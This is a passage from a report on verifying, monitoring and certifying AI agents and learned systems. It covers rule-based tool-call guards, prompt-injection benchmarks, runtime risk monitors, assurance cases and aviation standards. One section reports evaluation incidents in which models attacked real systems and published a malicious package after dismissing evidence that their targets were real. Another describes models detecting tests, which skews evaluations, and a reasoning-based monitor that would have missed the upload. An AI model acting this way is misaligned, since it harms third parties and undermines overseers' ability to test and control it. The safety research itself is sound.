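Five rules of this form, covering payments, deletions and other risky actions, flagged 70% of the successful attacks but also 29% of 123 harmless runs. For the banking tasks, the researchers replaced the approval condition with a requirement that the payee already appear in the account's records, which they could check from the logs. Detection fell from 79% to 70%, and false alarms fell from 44% to 24% of the 25 harmless runs. The missing approvals are a fault of the benchmark, not of agents in general. In about half of 1,980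 recorded customer-service conversations from another benchmark, τ-bench, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

### Enforcing rules at the tool call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules that act before a call takes effect. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money (trigger) and the recipient is not a family member (condition), the software asks the user to confirm (response). Other responses stop the agent, substitute a prescribed action or ask the model to reconsider.

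In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules blocked every hazardous task in ten categories, while completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result shows that the rules stop known hazards. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet. This protects a laptop, but it also stops the robot from watering a plant that someone forgot to list.

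Several systems from 2026 extend this approach to rules about the whole history of a run. *VIGIL* (2026) turns each check into a single query for an automated solver. With *AgentLTL* (2026), a monitor can tell two identical answers apart by whether the agent looked up the evidence first. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates what the agent guarantees from what it assumes about its environment, as the component specifications for the braking car do.

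Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, go further and prove the checker itself correct. They write policies in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and prove that every call the checker allows satisfies the policy's formal meaning. The checker blocks a call if any evidence is missing or malformed. It takes evidence from the company's database and its own log, so a planted note claiming the customer has already agreed has no effect.

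The researchers tested the system with five Qwen models on two benchmarks. One, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The other, DTap, tests agents against malicious instructions that are either given directly or hidden in data.

| Measure | No guard | Guard that explains each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls carried out | At least 33 | 0 |
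| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeed | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: hidden attacks that succeed | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The strict policy in the last row let agents on DTap read data but not change it, so the guard also blocked most legitimate work. On the phone-company tasks, which seldom require changes, the guard cut direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% without affecting ordinary tasks.

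On τ²-bench, the guard reduced forbidden calls from 33 to zero, but this overstates its benefit. The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, or 2%. A language model that judged the conversations against the full written policy found violations in 9.7% without the guard and 6.5% with it. Some of the violations it reported with the guard were its own mistakes, and others concerned requirements that the Lean policy left out. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which tested different checks on the same benchmark, found no significant effect. The largest model Sankar and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest agents.

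### Estimating risk from agent logs

A rule about a single call may take effect too late. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It is allowed to leave, and to stay out each further minute until the tenth.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk in advance with a Markov chain learned from logs. It describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of facts follows another, and adds one to the count of every possible transition so that those missing from the logs do not get a probability of zero. In operation, the monitor looks up the probability that the robot will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

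In an invented example, a robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step, it returns with probability 0.7, stays away with probability 0.2 and exceeds the time limit with probability 0.1. If returning ends the danger, the probability of ever exceeding the limit is 0.1/(1 − 0.2) = 0.125. The probability of staying safe is therefore 0.875, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would intervene as soon as the robot left.

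The researchers tested the method on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its instructions.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Warning at the strict threshold was better on both measures than stopping at the lenient one. Stopping at the strict threshold prevented most harm but left nine in ten tasks unfinished.

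These probabilities are rough because the researchers learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculated that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs per household task to guarantee with 95% confidence that an estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The chain also assumes that the few recorded facts contain everything relevant to the future, but an agent's next action can depend on a sentence it read fifty steps earlier. A change of model or instructions can also make old logs unrepresentative.

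### Distributed proof checking at runtime

When several agents work together, checking each one separately may miss their combined effect. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proposes a hierarchy of proof checkers for this case. An agent may propose any change, and the system does not inspect its reasoning. Instead, a local copy of Lean checks a proof that the change satisfies that agent's rules. A parent component must then collect its members' votes and check the rules they share before the change can take effect. The parent can also belong to a larger group.

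Gopinath proves in Lean that if every component meets its local obligations, the whole hierarchy satisfies the top-level specification. A separate theorem shows that, for a team of agents under a supervisor, a safe joint result stays safe whatever the agents propose.

In one example, the rules allow a total that the supervisor would have refused, even though every check works correctly. Two agents share a budget of 10, and the supervisor approves only totals up to 5. The first agent spends 2, and the supervisor approves this and lets the second agent act alone. The second agent then spends 6, and the system accepts the total of 8 because it is within the budget.

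Gopinath has proved theorems about this design but has not built the distributed system. To apply the theorems, engineers would have to show that the running software matches the model and that every relevant effect passes through the checkers. If an agent has a company card that the checkers do not control, the budget theorem does not cover what it spends on the card. The state must also be the same when Lean checks the proof and when the change takes effect, and the facts the proof relies on must be true. The theorems do not guarantee progress, since one member that never agrees can block the team.

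### Open-ended actions and harmful text

The methods described so far need a list of actions with known effects, which some tools don't have. A general command line, for example, can delete a file, send it abroad or do nothing, depending on what the agent types. The LEANGUARD policies block such tools. Fixed categories of risky action also leave gaps. Of 483 recorded attacks in another benchmark, STAC, 136 ended in an action outside Kekatos and colleagues' five categories, such as a change to a spam filter or a calendar.

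Agents can also cause harm without using a tool. In DTap's customer service and travel tests, attacks that did harm through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30% of guarded conversations, compared with 41% of unguarded ones. In the medical tests, an agent could give a false diagnosis or ignore a patient's allergy without making a forbidden call.

"Harmful advice", like "pedestrian", cannot be defined by a formula. A second language model can judge the text, but its errors then need to be handled like those of a perception network. That would mean measuring its error rates, arguing that the test data are representative, and limiting what the agent may do when the judge is wrong.

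### A test environment with an open connection

Four incidents in 2026 show what can happen when an assumption about an agent's surroundings fails. Anthropic's Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and the models broke into real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

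Network isolation was the condition that needed checking. The argument for running these exercises without the usual safeguards was that they could not harm anything outside, which was true only if there was no outside connection. A program could have checked this before each run by trying to reach an outside address, and could have monitored network traffic during the run. Neither check requires analyzing the model. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor network activity throughout (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

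The same guidance changes the instruction "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet." The original wording was a claim about the environment that became false when the isolation failed, whereas a rule would have remained valid.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The company's September assessment also found misaligned behaviour. The models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and took harmful actions to finish their task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Another model stopped when it realised its target was real, but carried on in most reruns from that point. A model's own judgement is therefore a poor substitute for a check on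 the network.

Monitors that depend on the model's account of events have a related weakness. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the package upload because it treated the environment as simulated, based on that reasoning.

### Models that recognise a test

In the incidents, models treated a real environment as a test. Tests are also harder to learn from when a model recognises them as tests. Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation and measured how often each model took a severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The rates may therefore overstate how often the models would do this in a real system, and Anthropic cannot tell by how much.

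Tests can also underestimate the rate of harmful actions if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. After 150 runs without a harmful action, engineers could normally conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 2%. That conclusion requires the test runs to be a fair sample of real ones. They are not a fair sample if the model responds to signs that it is in a test, and repeating the same test does not correct this.

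Newer models may make this worse. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

Rules enforced at the tool call avoid part of the problem. The payment monitor blocks an unapproved payment whether or not the model treats the money as real. But engineers still need tests to estimate how often the model will attempt harmful actions that no rule covers.

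### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework for proofs about AI systems, with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it fails to. The car that must stop for a pedestrian has all three on a small scale: its equations of motion, its ten-foot rule, and the proof that it obeys the rule under those equations. The framework is meant to do the same for far more capable systems and far larger parts of the world.

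Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, while the most serious threats from AI arise in the physical world. To prove that a system will not help cause an epidemic, for example, engineers would need a far more accurate model of biology and human behaviour than any that exists, and measurements of the world's present state as input.

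Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that a guarantee holds only relative to its world model, but argues that the model need not be complete. In her view, it can include its own uncertainty and use cautious assumptions, and engineers can start with narrower tasks.

The reply is persuasive for tasks such as refunds, where a database records nearly everything the rule depends on. A cautious model helps less with an agent that may write anything to anyone. If the model allows for every way people might react, almost any message could lead to harm, so the verifier will reject nearly all of them. The robot with the oversized error bound had the same problem on a smaller scale.

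Progress so far has been on parts of the framework. In 2024, the British research agency ARIA set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on the idea. LEANGUARD has a specification and a proved checker, but it uses the current state of a database instead of a world model and does not predict the effects of a call. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda with a similar division of labour for vehicles and robots. The language model would help to build explicit models and plans, but it would not be the trusted core of the system. Other tools would check the models and plans, and a verified controller would take over when a monitor raised an alarm.

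### What cheaper proofs change

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line Lean proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Because the computer checked each line, nobody had to read them to trust the result.

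Making proofs of this kind easier to produce would help close several of the gaps described earlier, which are mathematical statements that nobody had found time to prove. For instance, the cruise-control monitor lacked a proof that its two translations of one formula have the same meaning, and the braking condition for a car with three kinds of sensor error at once still needed its own proof. Whether a program matches Gopinath's design is also partly a question that a proof could settle. AI could also redo proofs after each software update. However, proofs about large neural networks may still take a lot of computation if they require billions of separate cases and no shorter argument exists.

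The Riemann hypothesis was also an unusually convenient target, because its statement fits in a few lines of Lean and mathematicians agree on what it means. An agent's policy has no such agreed form. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules to express the parts of three customer-service policies that concern tool calls. An AI tool drafted the rules and people corrected them. Two of the rules are stricter than the written policies, and 164 calls were blocked only because of those two. The proofs are valid with or without them, and would not have revealed a missing rule.

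For agents, choosing the model and the specification is therefore the harder part, and faster proofs make it a larger share of the work. AI can help with this part too. Zheng and colleagues suggest using it to extract requirements from documents and look for missing assumptions, provided engineers check the results for contradictions, trace each rule to a requirement and compare it with the system's observed behaviour. When proofs take hours instead of months, engineers can also try several versions of a rule and see which actions each one forbids. They could compare all three versions of the payment rule this way, but the bank and its customers would still have to decide whether "fine, go ahead" approves one payment or every payment to that account.

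## Do certifiers accept this evidence, and how is it kept valid after approval?

An authority that decides whether a product may go into service needs an argument that the proofs and test results show the product is acceptably safe. Engineers in aviation, defence and infrastructure often present this argument as an assurance case, which makes claims about a system in a stated use and supports each one with narrower claims or evidence.

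### One claim traced to its evidence

The emergency braking system that Vin and colleagues analysed is an example. The main claim is that the car always stays more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. This claim applies only when neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second and the following car starts at rest and far enough back.

| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The car stays more than 5 m behind the car ahead | Proof that the four claims below imply it |
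| Distance | The estimated distance is within 10 cm of the true one | Without rain or snow, behind a car at least 1.8 m wide: a proof about the median of three readings, plus the sensor makers' guarantees. Otherwise: simulated tests |
| Command | The controller orders full braking when the estimate is too short | Proof |
| Brakes | Full braking cuts the speed by a fixed amount at each step until the car stops | Assumption, with a probability of at least 99% |
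| Speed | The speedometer is correct | Assumption |

Engineers could add a monitor that compares the car's measured deceleration with the deceleration assumed in the brakes claim. If the monitor raises an alarm, they have to withdraw the brakes claim and the safety claim, because nothing else in the argument supports the assumed deceleration. The distance, command and speed claims still hold, so they don't have to test perception again, but they do need new evidence about the brakes and a new proof that the weaker deceleration is enough.

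An alarm from a rain sensor has a smaller effect, because the simulated tests still support the distance claim without the laser maker's guarantee. The safety claim still holds, but with a lower probability, at least 92.3% averaged over all conditions outside the guarantees. In rain alone, the probability could be higher or lower than this average.

### How ScenicProver combines proofs, tests and assumptions

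Vin and colleagues' tool, ScenicProver, assembles such arguments and calculates a probability for the main claim. Each piece of evidence has a lower bound on the probability that its claim holds, and a confidence in that bound. The tool treats a proof as certain. When several claims must all hold, it adds up their probabilities of failure, which gives a cautious estimate of the chance that at least one fails, whether or not the failures are independent.

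In the braking example, the distance claim fails with a probability of at most 4.41% and the brakes claim with at most 1%, so the safety claim holds with a probability of at least 94.59%. Each bound has a confidence of 99.9%. Vin and colleagues assume the pieces of evidence are independent, so the overall confidence is 0.999², or 99.8%.

The sensor makers' guarantees apply in about 35% of the simulated scenes. ScenicProver counts these scenes as successes without running them and uses the whole eight hours of testing on the others. Without the guarantees, eight hours of testing gave a bound of 91.55%. With them, ScenicProver exceeded that bound within 15 minutes.

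The published counts cast some doubt on this gain. Outside the guaranteed conditions, perception failed in 197 of 3,643 usable simulations, or 5.4%. If it never failed inside them, the failure rate over all conditions should be about 3.6%. In the actual test over all conditions, it failed in 220 of 3,594 simulations, or 6.1%, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The simulated sensors may have violated their guarantees, in which case 94.59% is not a valid bound. Engineers who use an assumption to replace tests should still run some tests where the assumption applies.

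The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in wind and must stay more than a metre from the wall and the floor. None of the simulated flights failed. The tool counted 3,718 successes instead of 1,752, which raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81% at 99.9% confidence. It simulated only 1,738 of the 3,718 and inferred the rest from proofs and assumptions about the sensors and the drone's response to commands.

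Both results apply only to the simulated systems.

### Updating the argument after a change

An assurance case can go out of date when engineers retrain a network or when the environment changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that keeps one argument up to date through design, operation and later modifications.

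Engineers draw the argument as a diagram and attach labels to its claims. A label can name the monitor for an assumption or give the estimated cost of renewing a piece of evidence. If the monitor detects a violation, the claim is marked "Reopened" and linked to the log. A claim is also reopened if its confidence score falls below a limit such as 0.95. After a modification, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then plan new proofs, simulations or manual reviews for the invalid and uncertain claims, taking into account the cost and each claim's importance for safety.

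The case study uses an illustrative wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it when radiation passes a higher one. The robot then waits for people to retrieve it. The researchers used the model checker FDR4 to prove that the modelled safety controller never deadlocks and always responds to the same events in the same way. They used PRISM to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

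The researchers automated the link between PRISM and the argument. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a plug-in reruns PRISM and rebuilds the corresponding claims with the new results. Engineers still have to link the FDR4 results and insert the labels by hand. The researchers leave the framework's monitoring and modification phases, and its use with learned components, to future work.

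Even the automated part leaves important decisions to people. If the probability of completing a patrol falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the plug-in can insert the new number, but someone has to decide whether 0.95 is acceptable. People also have to check that each formula matches its description. According to one description in the study, warning-level radiation always triggers the robot's Caution mode. The formula requires only that, at some point in each run, the radiation is at the warning level while the robot is in Caution mode. A robot that ignored the first warning and reacted to a later one would satisfy it. The plug-in would not reveal this mismatch, although the study's FDR4 model separately compares each radiation reading with the speed command that follows.

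The tools need assurance too. Weyns and colleagues point out that if a system relies on a model checker to produce new evidence during operation, someone has to certify the model checker for that purpose. They also require that human experts be able to audit the updated argument, for instance after an accident.

### Permissions that widen and narrow

These updates change the evidence for a use that an authority has already approved. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose that the approval itself should change too. Regulators would approve pairs of a use and a context, such as parcel delivery in a suburb, and revise the list as they learn more. Testing would have three stages:

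1. In early-phase testing, engineers work with models and in the laboratory. They can still change the design cheaply.
2. In transitional testing, they run the system in the real world under close control, and deliberately look for conditions in which it fails.
3. In confirmatory testing, the system operates in its approved uses and contexts under heavy monitoring, which engineers reduce as they learn how it behaves. This stage can also reveal that the system works as designed but does not do what its users want.

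A system can return to an earlier stage at any time. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare the scheme to US drug approval, where regulators first permit limited uses and extend them as evidence of safety accumulates.

One example is a delivery drone that must land immediately if it loses its radio connection, but must not land on a delivery robot that uses the same streets. The model has one probability for losing the connection and another for regaining it. If the two are equal and the drone makes the best available choices, it completes its delivery safely with a probability of at least about 93%. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, engineers have to repeat the calculation.

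Regulators might permit flights only where the probability of losing the connection is at most 0.15. The suburb could meet this limit while a city with dense concrete buildings does not. The operator could then install more transmitters in the city, or restrict the drone to routes with rooftops where it can land safely. With suitable rooftops, the modelled drone avoids the robot whatever the two probabilities are, though it may have to wait a long time. If the signal in the suburb later deteriorated and the probability rose above 0.15, the drone would lose its permission to fly there.

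The objection to this approach is that the public bears some of the risk while engineers gather evidence. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, pedestrians who walk past a test vehicle have not agreed to take part. The usual reply is that engineers can deploy in stages, for example by starting in an industrial park with little public traffic.

Staging reduces the number of people at risk, but early stages provide far fewer than the millions of hours needed to measure rare failures. Regulators who widen the permitted uses therefore always accept some risk that the earlier stages could not measure. The argument for staging is most convincing if regulators widen the uses in small steps and can quickly reverse each one.

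### Aviation in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning but has not yet turned all of it into rules. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI, from systems that only process information to automation with little or no human intervention. An applicant has to declare an operational domain and provide evidence that the system works safely and reliably within it. For a learned component, this includes evidence about how engineers selected and labelled the data, whether the data are representative, and how well the model generalises. EASA also suggests that authorities ask how the operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

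EASA's current guidance, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight. In June 2026, the agency released a draft that extends it to more advanced automation and to reinforcement learning. A separate proposal from November 2025, *NPA 2025-07*, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI. EASA's September paper still listed it as a proposal.

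According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the guidance gives developers only limited help in turning assumptions about a whole system's operation into evidence about a neural network.

The standards organisation ASTM takes a different approach in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which describes an arrangement for drones similar to the Simplex architecture. The main function may be a neural network that engineers have not verified to the usual aviation standards. The monitor, the switch and the fallback (called the recovery function) must meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets. The arrangement covers only conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work.

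This division helps keep an approval valid. ASTM intends it to let companies upgrade the unverified function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. An argument that relies on the monitor and recovery function can remain valid after the main network is retrained. But the monitor may use only data that another verified component has checked. If the monitor needs a distance that only a camera network can supply, checking that distance raises the same difficulties with learned perception as before.

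F3269-21 is a voluntary practice, not law, so its "shall" statements bind only companies that want to comply with it. When ASTM published it, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions.

### Road vehicles

Two voluntary standards deal with risks that remain when every part of a vehicle works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", including hazards such as glare that hides a pedestrian from a working camera. It requires developers to identify such conditions, reduce the risk from known hazardous situations, and search for unknown ones. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products more broadly. It requires a complete safety case (an assurance case about safety) but lets developers choose their verification methods.

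| Text | Operating conditions | Learned components | Monitoring | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance and proposals | Evidence within a declared operational domain | Evidence about data, generalisation and robustness | Detection of declining performance and changed data | Guidance, and specifications still at the proposal stage in September 2026 |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Conditions that both the monitor and the recovery function cover | May remain unverified behind a verified monitor | Continuous, on board, with a recovery function | Voluntary |
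| ISO 21448 | Search for conditions that cause hazards without a fault | Advice in an annex | Observation of vehicles in service | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Argument that the safety case covers the operational design domain | Argument about training, data and testing | Measurements that test claims in the safety case | Voluntary |

A law, a regulator or a contract can make a voluntary standard binding. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The federal regulator, NHTSA, doesn't approve vehicles before sale. It acts mainly through investigations and recalls, as it did with Waymo. A car maker can therefore use a new verification method that no federal authority has accepted.

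### Approving a product and accepting a method

When an authority certifies an aircraft system, it accepts the evidence as a whole for that system in its stated use. The certificate does not show that the authority will accept a perception contract or an error table as sufficient evidence for a different aircraft. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the agency is approaching its first approvals of AI systems, but these would not by themselves establish a general method for verifying neural networks. Ryan (2026) describes in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* a move towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

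Authorities can also accept a method without approving any product. Since 2011, the supplement DO-333 has set out how applicants can use formal proofs as evidence for conventional aviation software. Applicants who follow it must still show that the whole aircraft is safe. The supplement was not written for neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data.

EASA proposes that an AI-based tool that helps to produce evidence may not need its own approval if its output is fully and independently verified. Vin and colleagues used the AI tool Claude Code to write the proofs for their drone, and Lean then checked them. Under EASA's proposal, the authority might not need to approve Claude Code for this task, but it would still need reason to trust Lean and to agree that the proved statements describe the drone. Most neural-network verifiers don't produce a proof that can be checked this way,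 so an authority would have to examine the verifier itself.
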